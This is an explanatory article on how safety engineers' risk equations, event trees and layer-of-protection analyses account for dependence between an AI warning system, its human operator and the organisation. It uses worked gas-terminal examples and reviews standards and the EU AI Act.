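# How risk equations treat human, technical and organisational interaction in AI-assisted safety-critical systems

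## How safety engineers express and calculate risk

Safety engineers describe the risk of a plant, a vehicle or a weapon by listing the accidents it could have and estimating how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Companies and regulators use the estimates to judge whether a design is safe enough and which safeguards are worth their cost. The methods come largely from nuclear engineering and aerospace. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes, to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to a NASA overview (2018). In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a full risk assessment of commercial nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study.

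Some of the systems engineers analyse this way now include an AI system that warns or advises a human operator. The chance of an accident then depends on how often the AI and the operator each fail, how they affect each other, and how the company running the system trains its staff and maintains its equipment. Researchers disagree about whether the standard expression for risk, which is simple enough to calculate by hand, can account for those effects.

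### Three questions and a list of answers

Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author explain their own usage.

Engineers have a working definition all the same. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One set of answers is a *risk triplet*: an accident scenario s, its likelihood f and its consequences c. The risk is the full set of triplets:

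R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where N is the number of scenarios on the list. Kaplan and Garrick themselves wrote p and x for the second and third items. The letters f and c are those of Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, three engineers in Norway who want to add a term to the equation. The triplet is also standard teaching material: Idaho National Laboratory includes it among the basic concepts in its course on *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), the calculation of scenario likelihoods and consequences from models of the system.

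Each sᵢ is a category of scenarios, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and the categories must not overlap or the analyst will count the same accident twice. The consequences can have several components, such as deaths, money and environmental damage. The likelihood can be a frequency, which one could in principle count (so many times a year), or a probability, by which Kaplan and Garrick mean a degree of confidence. When nobody knows the frequency, they replace the single number fᵢ with a probability curve over its possible values, so that the stated risk includes the analyst's uncertainty.

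Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had pointed out that no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had failed to think of. They proposed to estimate its frequency as they would for any other category, starting from the evidence that no such accident had occurred in all the years of operation so far. This gives engineers an estimate of how often unlisted accidents occur, but does not identify what those accidents might be.

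### From the list to a single cell

Few decision-makers want to read a list of several hundred scenarios, so analysts shorten it. The following example uses made-up figures for an imaginary fuel depot with only three possible accidents.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | People injured | Frequency × injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash fire at a valve | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fire in the pump house | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
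| Explosion | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Kaplan and Garrick themselves condense such a table into a risk curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their frequencies, starting with the worst. At this depot, an accident that injures at least 1,000 people happens 0.0001 times a year, one that injures at least 10 happens 0.0101 times, and one that injures anybody happens 0.1101 times. The curve shows how often the depot should expect harm of at least a given size, but not how each accident happens.

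A shorter summary multiplies each frequency by its consequence and adds the results:

f₁ × c₁ + f₂ × c₂ + … + f_N × c_N

For the depot this gives 0.3 injuries a year. This is an average over a very long time and doesn't show the spread around it. A second depot with 0.3 flash fires a year, and no possibility of anything worse, would get the same score.

The *product form* reduces risk further, to a single likelihood multiplied by a single consequence. An analyst can choose one scenario to represent the rest, which gives the depot a risk of 0.1 but leaves out two of its three accidents. Or the analyst can multiply the frequency of accidents of any kind, 0.1101, by the average harm, about 2.7 people injured per accident. This reproduces the 0.3, although no accident on the list injures 2.7 people.

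Kaplan and Garrick objected to the product form in the same paper that introduced the triplet, so it is a little unfair that critics of that form sometimes target them. They called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". For a single scenario, multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent mishap, as the right-hand column of the table shows three times. For many scenarios, it gives the mean of the risk curve, but in their view the risk was the whole curve, or a family of curves once uncertainty is included. They showed how to reduce risk to one number, but warned that doing so loses a great deal of information.

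Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly writes that the product can serve a decision-maker who cares about average losses, but is insufficient for one who is risk-averse and gives the extremes more weight. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, thinks that even the triplet is incomplete and wants to add a fourth item for how the decision-maker feels about each outcome. Paté-Cornell would keep such preferences out of the estimate and consider them only when making the decision. This would let people with different attitudes to risk check each other's calculations.

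The last reduction is the *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. In the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard, severity runs from Negligible to Catastrophic and probability from Frequent down to Improbable, with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. Each combination has a label. For example, "Serious" covers both a Catastrophic mishap (for instance, a death or a loss of $10 million or more) whose probability is Remote and an injury that causes a lost day of work and happens frequently.

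A risk matrix hides differences between risks within the same band. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page of official guidance, gives the example of a frequency band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity band from 1 to 10 casualties. The expected harm is 0.00001 casualties a year at the lower ends of both bands and 0.001 at the upper ends, so risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry also warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one accident into several narrower ones. Each then has a lower frequency and may fall into a lower-risk cell, although the plant is as dangerous as before. Because users place issues on the matrix one at a time, it also does not show the total risk.

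Many organisations then number the bands and compute a score for each cell. Wall reports that they most often multiply the two band numbers, which resembles the product form but is not equivalent to it. Suppose each band covers ten times the frequency or severity of the one below it. A cell in likelihood band 1 and severity band 4 scores 4, as does a cell in band 2 for both, but the first represents ten times the expected harm of the second. Adding the band numbers, as the International Maritime Organization's matrix does, would reflect this difference, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

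*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, ranking them by matrix can be worse than ranking them at random. This is a concern for industrial safety, where small leaks usually outnumber large ones.

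Because of these weaknesses, the Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix as a coarse sift early in a project and says that nobody should rely on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues. The matrix also only displays risk. The likelihood that decides the row has to come from expert judgement, accident records or a model of how the accident unfolds. In a system where an AI advises a person, that model has to describe both the person and the AI.

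### People, machines and the company around them

An *AI-assisted system* is a safety-critical system in which an AI system advises or warns a human operator, who decides what to do. A system is safety-critical if its failure could harm people or the environment. For example, software at a gas terminal predicts how a leak will spread and warns the control room. Flehmig and colleagues call these systems "AI-enabled" and use the refuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen as their case study.

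The *operator* is the person who has to act on the warning, in this case whoever sits in the control room and can close a valve. The *organisation* is the company, including its procedures, training, staffing and safety culture. It decides, for example, whether one or two people watch the screens at night.

*Interaction* is the effect that the operator, the technology and the organisation have on one another's performance. It can happen in a single step, as when an alarm prompts an operator to check a gauge ten minutes earlier than she otherwise would have. It can also build up slowly. Flehmig and colleagues describe how a very reliable AI, combined with untrained and inattentive operators, can produce an unplanned habit of complacency. In another of their examples, a minor sensor glitch that affects the AI's output combines with the operator's existing slight doubts about the system, and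 the operator ignores a critical warning.

The standard definitions allow for people. The Department of Defense counts personnel as part of a "system", along with hardware, software and facilities, and Paté-Cornell lists human actions among the events that make up a scenario. But the Department of Defense gives a low rank to safeguards that depend on a person's response. In its list of five ways to reduce a risk, ordered from most to least effective, warning devices come fourth. They rank below engineered features that interrupt an accident by themselves, such as an automatic shutdown, and above only signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An AI that advises an operator counts as a warning device in this ranking, however sophisticated its predictions.

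### An event tree for a gas-release warning system

Engineers often estimate the likelihood of a scenario with an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from one hazardous event and branches at each safeguard, with a probability on each branch. The analyst calculates how often a path occurs by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along that path. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* describes the method as most effective where several safeguards stand between the event and the accident, and includes operator interventions among the steps a tree can follow.

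The multiplication relies on a rule that Paté-Cornell calls essential to all such computations:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

If A is the failure of one safeguard and B the failure of another, the second factor, p(B given A), is the *conditional failure probability*, the probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed. Engineers call it *dependence* when one failure changes the probability of the other. If the failures are independent, p(B given A) equals p(B), and the analyst can simply multiply p(A) by p(B).

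The numbers in this example are invented. A gas terminal has 2 dangerous releases a year. An operator watches the instruments and closes a valve if he notices a release in time. If he misses it and the gas builds up, an automatic system shuts the terminal down. An accident happens only if the shutdown also fails. Without AI, the operator misses 10% of releases. The shutdown fails on 1% of demands, which are the occasions when it has to act.

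Without the AI the tree has two branching points. Of the 2 releases a year the operator stops 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 and misses 2 × 0.10 = 0.2. The shutdown faces those 0.2 releases a year, or one every five years. It deals with 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 and fails on the remainder:

2 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.002 accidents a year

That is one accident in 500 years.

Now the company installs an AI system that detects releases and warns the operator. The system has a 0.05 probability of missing a release. The example assumes for now that the operator obeys every warning and, when the AI gives no warning, still has the usual chance of noticing the release from the other instruments. The tree gains a branching point and has four possible endings.

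| AI | Operator | Automatic shutdown | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Obeys | No demand | Release stopped | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| Silent | Notices unaided | No demand | Release stopped | 2 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Silent | Misses | Works | Terminal shut down | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Silent | Misses | Fails | Accident | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |

The four frequencies add up to 2 because every release ends in one of the four outcomes. The accident frequency is now 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years, which is a twentieth of the earlier 0.002. Demands on the shutdown also fall, from one in five years to one in a hundred.

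Each row of the table becomes a risk triplet once the analyst attaches a consequence to it. If the harm done by an accident stays the same, the risk given by the product form falls by the same factor of twenty. On a matrix with tenfold bands, the accident would move down one or two rows, because 0.0001 falls exactly on the line between two bands and someone would have to choose which band it belongs in.

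The factor of twenty is the reciprocal of the AI's miss rate, 1 ÷ 0.05. The calculation gives the company full credit for the AI as an extra safeguard and treats everything else about the terminal as unchanged. This relies on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the AI's misses and the operator's are independent. The figure of 0.10 is how often the operator misses a release of any kind, but the tree applies it to releases the AI has already missed, which may well be hard for anybody to detect. If so, adding the AI reduces risk by less than the tree shows. The figure also comes from an operator who had no AI to rely on. Using it again in the second tree assumes that he watches his instruments just as closely after years of working with a system that nearly always warns him.

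The first row assumes that he obeys every warning in time. The tree starts with a real release, so it leaves out the false alarms that could lead him to doubt the system and then ignore a warning or respond too late.

The shutdown's 0.01 rests on a similar assumption, that the shutdown fails no more often when the AI and the operator have already failed. Engineers have long known that this kind of assumption can be wrong for hardware. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* describes two valves of similar design on redundant lines, with the same workload and surroundings, which are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates imply. If one gas sensor fed both the AI and the shutdown, their failures would be linked in a similar way.

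The tree also assumes that the company's managers will keep spending as much on pipes, inspections and staff after buying a better warning system, because it starts from 2 releases a year both with and without the AI.

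## Where interaction drops out of the calculation

The gas-terminal tree left out any effect of the AI on the operator, although the conditional failure probability in the multiplication rule can include it. In cases like this, the multiplication is correct, but analysts have already lost the interaction while collecting and arranging their numbers.

Interaction can drop out of the calculation at four points: when analysts divide the system into parts and estimate each one separately, when they give the operator a standard failure probability, when they leave out the organisation because it has no failure rate, and when they report a number without the assumptions it depends on.

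### Dividing the system into parts

Analysts cannot put a gas terminal through thousands of dangerous releases and count the accidents, so they estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. The AI's developer might measure its miss rate on recorded leaks, the shutdown system's manufacturer might have test results, and the operator's failure rate might come from plant records or a published table. Even if all three figures are accurate, they don't show how the operator performs alongside this particular AI, because nobody has measured the two together.

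Analysts also divide up human tasks. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 risk studies of fuel storage sites for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. Companies had submitted the studies after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. Some studies split the event that starts an accident into several components, gave each its own error probability and assumed the components were independent. The reviewers warned that this could produce unrealistically low frequencies.

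Suppose an analyst divides "operator fills the wrong tank" into choosing the tank, opening the valves and checking the level, gives each step a 0.1 chance of error, and multiplies them to get 0.001. But an operator who misreads the tank number in his instructions will choose the wrong tank, open the wrong valves and check the wrong gauge. The probability is then much closer to 0.1, and dividing the task into three steps has made the depot look a hundred times safer.

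Flehmig and colleagues describe a similar problem in their hydrogen case study. Their AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, which gives the control room time to act before the automatic shutdown. They compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. In the standard calculation, these additions reduce missed predictions, so the risk falls. They object that the additions also complicate the operators' job. Operators may respond worse than before if nobody explains the monitor to them or if it contradicts their own judgement. The event tree could include this effect in its branch for the operators' response, but an analyst who updates only the AI's numbers will miss it. The comparison is qualitative, so it shows how the additions could worsen the operators' response but not how likely that is.

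### A fixed credit for the operator

*Layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) is a simplified method that process companies use to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. According to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s. The analyst takes one hazardous scenario and estimates how often each possible starting event occurs. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed, adds the results for all the starting events and compares the total with a target.

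Chambers gives the example of a depot that receives petrol by ship 50 times a year. Operators connect the ship to the wrong tank once in every 200 transfers, which makes 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 errors a year. If the tank starts to overfill, its level gauge sounds an alarm. The gauge does not meet the standard for safety equipment, so the analyst may not assume a failure rate below 10% for the alarm layer. Using 10% gives 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 overfills a year, or one every 40 years, before counting any further safeguards.

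The usual figure for a person is also 0.1, which HSE guidance gives as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand. Stack and Delanoy of Dow write in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that many LOPA scenarios credit the operator, and that safety teams often find it difficult to judge whether the credit is right. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response actually succeeds 90% of the time. Chambers, Wilday and Turner found that analysts in the 15 depot studies usually took 0.1 for both the gauge and the operator from a table in an engineering standard, and offered no evidence for it.

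A fixed number makes sense for a machine. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation for equipment:

probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the equipment, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden failure lasts half the interval on average. An automatic shutdown with 0.02 hidden failures a year and an annual test would have a failure probability of 0.01, the figure in the gas-terminal tree.

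LOPA puts the operator's error probability in the same place in the calculation, but the operator has no equivalent of T. Engineers can test a valve every year and repair it if it has failed. Chambers asks how anyone would establish that an operator still performs as well as the original estimate assumed. That question is more pressing with an AI adviser, because years of correct warnings could change how closely the operator watches everything else.

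LOPA's rules do address dependence. Each layer must work independently of the other layers and of the event that started the accident. It must also be able to stop the accident alone, which for a human layer means that the operator can detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The company must have records to prove this. Chambers finds independence hard to demonstrate for operators, because the person who guards against a control failure is often the person controlling the process. HSE will refuse credit for a human layer if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor, acts through a valve that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time.

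The method therefore disallows credit where there is interaction and does not estimate the interaction's size. This is cautious, but it only works if somebody notices the interaction. Of the 15 studies, 11 included one layer in which an operator responded to a gauge alarm and another in which an operator responded to a separate, higher alarm. With a failure probability of 0.1 for each, the two layers together fail 1% of the time. That figure is right only if missing the first alarm makes an operator no more likely to miss the second, which is implausible if, for example, the operator has left the room. One company claimed failure probabilities of 0.3 for the response to an alarm and 0.4 for a manual shutdown from the control room. It had also listed a broken gauge as one way for the accident to start, although the alarm could not sound if the gauge had failed.

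In the gas terminal case, much depends on how the analyst chooses the layers. Under the LOPA rules, the AI and the operator would most naturally form a single layer, because the AI detects the release and the operator closes the valve. A less careful analyst might count the operator's response to the AI and the operator's own monitoring of the instruments as two separate layers.

| Treatment of the AI and the operator | Calculation | Accidents per year |
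|---|---|---|
| One LOPA layer | 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Two LOPA layers | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Event tree with independent misses | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The calculation with one layer shows the terminal as no safer than it was without the AI, while the event tree shows it as twenty times safer. The single-layer calculation overestimates the risk if the AI makes the operator much more reliable, and the other two underestimate it if the AI makes him complacent. None of the three uses information about how this operator works with this AI.

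The depot studies cover one industry in one country and do not concern AI, and the reviewers worked only from the companies' paperwork. Still, the habits they found would carry over easily to a system in which software generates the alarm.

### Staffing and training have no failure rate

A valve can be given a failure rate, such as 0.02 failures a year, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a training programme. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies for engineering, defines a *systematic failure* as one that follows from a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design, the operating procedure, the documentation or something similar. A misleading procedure belongs in this category because it misleads everyone who follows it until somebody rewrites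 it, so an annual failure rate would describe it badly.

One company in the depot review tried to include such conditions by multiplying its accident frequency by 0.2 for "staff training and familiarisation" and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the frequency to a tenth. Chambers and colleagues advised removing both multipliers. This seems right, because the operators' error probabilities should already reflect their training, and the company had no evidence that training would prevent four out of five of the remaining accidents.

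After the correction, however, training has no separate number and becomes a condition for the operator's 0.1 to be valid. If the company later halves its training budget or leaves only one person on the night shift, the calculated risk stays the same until someone revises the analysis.

Several of the studies included staffing, mostly where it lowered the estimated risk. Analysts argued that few people worked at the site, so few would be near the tank if it caught fire. Chambers and colleagues complained that some analysts then counted the low staffing a second time, in the probability of a death. A thinly staffed depot also has fewer people to notice that a tank is overflowing, so an analyst who uses staffing only to reduce the number of victims leaves out the way it increases the risk.

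Chambers thinks some of these mistakes happen because analysts work at a desk, without knowing how operators actually do the job. He reports that they rarely carry out a task analysis, a step-by-step study of what the operator has to do. Some of their assumptions are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The errors may cancel out, but he does not accept this as a defence.

### The knowledge behind the probability

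Aven (2010) writes a probability as P(A|K), where A is an event and K is the analyst's background knowledge, including data, models and assumptions. The probability can change when K changes, even if the plant stays the same. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell what K contained.

In one of Aven's examples, the managers of an offshore oil installation worry that some critical equipment is deteriorating. The maintenance department replies that a special programme will deal with it. An analyst then uses historical data to put the probability of a leak at 10%. This estimate is based on the assumption that the programme will work. The managers doubt that it will, but their concern is not reflected in the figure.

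Aven also discusses a plant for liquefied natural gas near Stavanger, about which the neighbours were unhappy. He illustrates the calculation with a small event tree. The probability of a release is 0.005. The gas ignites immediately with probability 0.3, in which case nobody outside the plant dies. Otherwise it ignites later with probability 0.2, and then causes either a fire that kills 5 people (0.4) or an explosion that kills 10 (0.6):

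Fire: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00028

Explosion: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00042

The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.00028 + 10 × 0.00042 = 0.0056.

In the real assessment, the analysts assumed that if a passing ship hit a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once. They therefore did not study the effects of a gas cloud drifting towards the public. The same assumption in Aven's tree would raise the probability of immediate ignition from 0.3 to 1 and reduce the expected deaths to zero. Aven cites Vinnem, who could not see how such a cold, heavy gas would ignite in this way and complained that nobody had tested how much the assumption affected the results. Vinnem also found that the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 between the first assessment and a later one that included the engineering details. According to Aven,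 the main risk report did not contain the word "uncertainty".

The plant's problem was physics, but an assumption about people can hide in K in the same way. In the gas-terminal tree, K includes the belief that the operator remains attentive. An analyst who doubts this can move the doubt into the calculation by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose she gives a 25% chance that the operator has become complacent, and thinks that he would then miss half of the releases that the AI misses:

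0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20

The operator's miss rate doubles, and so does the accident frequency, from 0.0001 to 0.0002 a year. Aven accepts this kind of adjustment but thinks no analyst can make it for everything in K. Some background knowledge will always remain, and much of it will be hard to quantify.

Kaplan and Garrick's method of drawing a probability curve for each uncertain frequency is only a partial solution. Aven writes that analysts normally draw curves for a few selected quantities, so the result reflects only some of the uncertainty. His worked example also treats the quantities as independent, meaning that new information about one would not change the analyst's view of another. An analyst who treated the AI and the operator this way could produce a wide range of results that appears to reflect the uncertainty but leaves out any effect of one on the other.

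He would rather analysts describe K and the remaining uncertainties alongside the probability. For the terminal, they would then at least state next to the 0.0001 that they assume the operator still checks his gauges. He also considers multiplying a model's output by a correction factor to make up for what the model omits. This could be more accurate, but analysts may lack the data to estimate the factor, which may depend on other quantities in the model. When a model is not good enough for its purpose, he advises improving it.

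### A search for the missing term

Before proposing their own term for the risk equation, Flehmig and colleagues searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and a preprint server for an existing one, using phrases such as "AI risk evaluation" and "socio-technical safety". They say they kept only peer-reviewed papers, standards and authoritative reports, although their references list a few of the cited works as preprints. For each work, they checked whether the expression for risk explicitly represented "socio-technical attributes", by which they mean the ways people, technology and organisations depend on one another.

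The study's general sources included ISO 31000 on risk management, IEC 31010 on assessment techniques and a textbook by Rausand and Haugen. Its AI sources were two standards (ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001), a review for Norway's offshore safety authority, Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety and several research papers. The study found no explicit socio-technical term in any of the risk expressions.

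Some approaches come close to including human, technical and organisational interaction in the risk calculation. Hendrycks's equation has extra factors for exposure and vulnerability, but Flehmig and colleagues consider it too general. Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher assess whether users understand the AI and are competent to work with it, but they leave out the organisation and have no formal equation. Koessler and Schuett recommend a method that covers the whole system, but only for finding hazards, not for calculating how likely they are.

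Flehmig and colleagues describe their review as "targeted rather than exhaustive" and accept that a general conclusion would need a more comprehensive one. They do not report how many works the search returned or how many they rejected. Their list contains no work devoted to human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates the probability of human error, and their search phrases were unlikely to find one. This omission matters because they looked for an interaction term in the equation, whereas human reliability analysts include the effects of training or time pressure in the error probabilities.

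*The Missing Variable* concedes most of this point. Its discussion says that socio-technical attributes can enter the traditional equation as *latent variables*, which affect the result without being terms in the equation, and that analysts may therefore neglect them. This is a more modest claim than the title suggests.

### Oversight in the standards and the EU AI Act

The wording of the standards supports the finding but also shows that little follows from it. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is not an equation, and adds that people usually express it through sources, events, consequences and likelihoods. ISO/IEC's report on AI uses a narrower definition for safety engineering, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither definition mentions operators or organisations, but neither mentions technical components such as pumps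 or software either, so the omission doesn't show that safety engineers ignore operators and organisations.

Elsewhere, the ISO/IEC report does include people, since its account of functional safety covers non-technical safeguards and human factors. It lists three steps for reducing risk: safe design, protective devices and information for users, but then covers AI only in protective devices. An AI that warns an operator could arguably count as part of a protective device or as information, depending on whether the company treats the operator's response as a safety function. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the report contains guidance, not requirements, although courts may use it as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

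The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is binding law and defines risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Article 9, companies that provide high-risk AI must identify and reduce its risks and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. They must also consider the training and experience they can expect users to have. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The article specifically mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence.

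These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the gas supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *The National Law Review* (July 2026) reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. His example is a hospital AI that finds tumours from patterns too subtle for human eyes. A doctor cannot verify its output by looking at the same image. Htin's criticism is a little too broad for the AI Act, which does mention training and over-reliance. But neither Article 9 nor Article 14 requires the provider to show how often an overseer would catch a wrong or missing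 warning.

HSE asks for more than this when it reviews a LOPA study. A fuel depot that claims its operators will stop nine overfills out of ten has to describe their tasks and supply evidence that the regulator can check, or it may lose the credit. The AI Act requires the provider to make human oversight possible, but not to show how effective it is. The difference is understandable because the Act also covers uses such as recruitment, where nobody calculates an accident frequency. But a company running a gas terminal could comply with Article 14 and still have no evidence for the operator's 0.10.

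### Can a scenario include everything?

Defenders of the risk triplet can reasonably reply that a scenario can be as detailed as the analyst likes. "The AI misses a release, the operator has stopped checking his gauges since the company cut his training, and the shutdown fails" is a valid scenario, and its likelihood takes full account of the interaction. If the analyst leaves it out, the fault is in her model rather than in the definition of risk.

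Garrick (2018), one of the inventors of the triplet, also blamed the models. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, he told a conference of risk analysts that incompleteness was the criticism of their work that stood out most. He thought they knew how to make more complete assessments, but "we just choose not to do them", he said, because regulations did not require the extra work and too many decision-makers considered compliance sufficient. If he is right, adding a symbol to the equation would do little good, because analysts would have the same reasons not to estimate it.

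Later in the same speech, Garrick described interaction as a gap in the methods that diligence alone would not close. He was concerned that risk assessments might not adequately represent how physical processes, hardware, software and human actions affect one another, and noted that a colleague had raised this in 1994. He hoped that computer simulations of an accident as it unfolds would help, although nobody had yet tested the new simulation platform in an industrial setting.

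Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" accidents doesn't help much either, because its frequency has to be estimated from past operation. A terminal that installed its AI last spring has little experience with the AI, and its longer record comes from operators who worked without it.

How far the reply succeeds therefore depends on which version of the calculation the analyst uses.

| Calculation | Can it represent interaction? | What analysts may leave out |
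|---|---|---|
| Product form or risk matrix | No. It has one likelihood and one consequence, and no causes of any kind | The model behind the likelihood |
| LOPA | No. It requires independent layers, so the analyst can only refuse credit | A check on whether two layers rely on the same person or sensor |
| Event tree | Yes, through conditional probabilities, but it is less suited to timing and gradual change | Figures for the operator that come from work with the AI |
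| Full set of triplets | Yes, if the analyst describes the interaction in a scenario | Unforeseen scenarios and the assumptions behind each likelihood |

The critics are right about the notation of the product form and LOPA. Their complaint about event trees and triplets is about how analysts use them, and the depot studies give it some support. Analysts in those studies often did not ask whether one operator was serving as two safeguards, though they had every opportunity to. To improve the gas terminal calculation, an analyst would need to replace the operator's 0.10 with the probability that he misses a release when the AI gives no alert.

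## How operator and AI errors combine

The gas-terminal tree used a single miss rate for the operator, but he can fail either when the AI is silent or after it has warned him. To cover both situations, the calculation needs three numbers:

- a, the AI's error rate (here, the share of releases it misses)
- m, the operator's failure rate when the AI is wrong
- i, the operator's failure rate when the AI is right

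The probability that the AI misses a release and the operator then fails is a × m. The probability that the AI gives a warning and the operator fails anyway is (1 − a) × i. Both cannot happen on the same release, so adding them gives the probability that the AI and the operator together fail to stop it:

P = a·m + (1 − a)·i

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula to clinicians who look for cancer in breast X-rays with the help of a computer tool that marks suspicious areas. They chose it because it requires no assumption about how the tool affects its user. An analyst can express any effect through m and i.

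### The gas terminal with dependent errors

The earlier event tree had a = 0.05, m = 0.10 and i = 0, which gives P = 0.005. Suppose instead that the operator has grown used to good warnings. He now misses 60% of the releases that the AI misses, and he also fails to act in time on 2% of its warnings:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

The automatic shutdown still fails on 1% of demands, so the accident frequency is 2 × 0.049 × 0.01 = 0.00098 a year.

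| Operator | m | i | P | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Independent misses, obeys every warning | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Dependent errors | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.00098 |
| Relies on the AI completely | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The AI still halves the risk, but the estimate that assumed independent errors was about ten times too low. The operator is also barely more useful than one who never looks at the gauges and always follows the AI.

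The operator fails to act on only 2% of good warnings, but these failures account for 0.019 of the 0.049 because the AI is right nineteen times as often as it is wrong. If m stays at 0.6, the AI makes the terminal more dangerous than it was before once i exceeds about 0.074, or one good warning in fourteen. Frequent false alarms could plausibly lead an operator to miss that many.

Strigini and his co-authors rearrange the formula as P = i + a × (m − i). At the terminal, this gives P = 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.049. Even a perfect AI would leave P at 0.02, and halving the AI's miss rate would reduce P only to 0.0345. The improvement could be smaller, because the operator may become less attentive as the AI gets better.

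### Hard cases for both

An operator can have a high m without being complacent if the AI tends to miss the releases that he would also find hard. Suppose one release in ten at the terminal is a slow seep.

| Release | Share | AI misses | Operator without AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow seep | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.176 |
| Ordinary leak | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| All releases | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0185 |

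For each type of release the misses are independent, and the overall miss rates are the familiar 0.05 and 0.10. Yet the AI and the operator both miss 1.85% of releases, nearly four times the 0.5% that multiplying the overall rates would give. The difference is the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one type of release to another:

P(both miss) = a × u + covariance = 0.005 + 0.0135 = 0.0185

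where u is the operator's miss rate without the AI. In the joint formula, the probability that both fail is a × m. Dividing 0.0185 by 0.05 therefore gives m = 0.37, for an operator who watches his gauges exactly as he always did. If the true figure is 0.6, his reaction to the AI's silence explains only the rise from 0.37. The covariance form leaves out the good warnings that he fails to act on, so an analyst has to add (1 − a) × i for those.

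A negative covariance would mean the AI is good at the cases people find hard. Strigini and his co-authors point out that such a tool could be very useful even if it did much worse on other cases.

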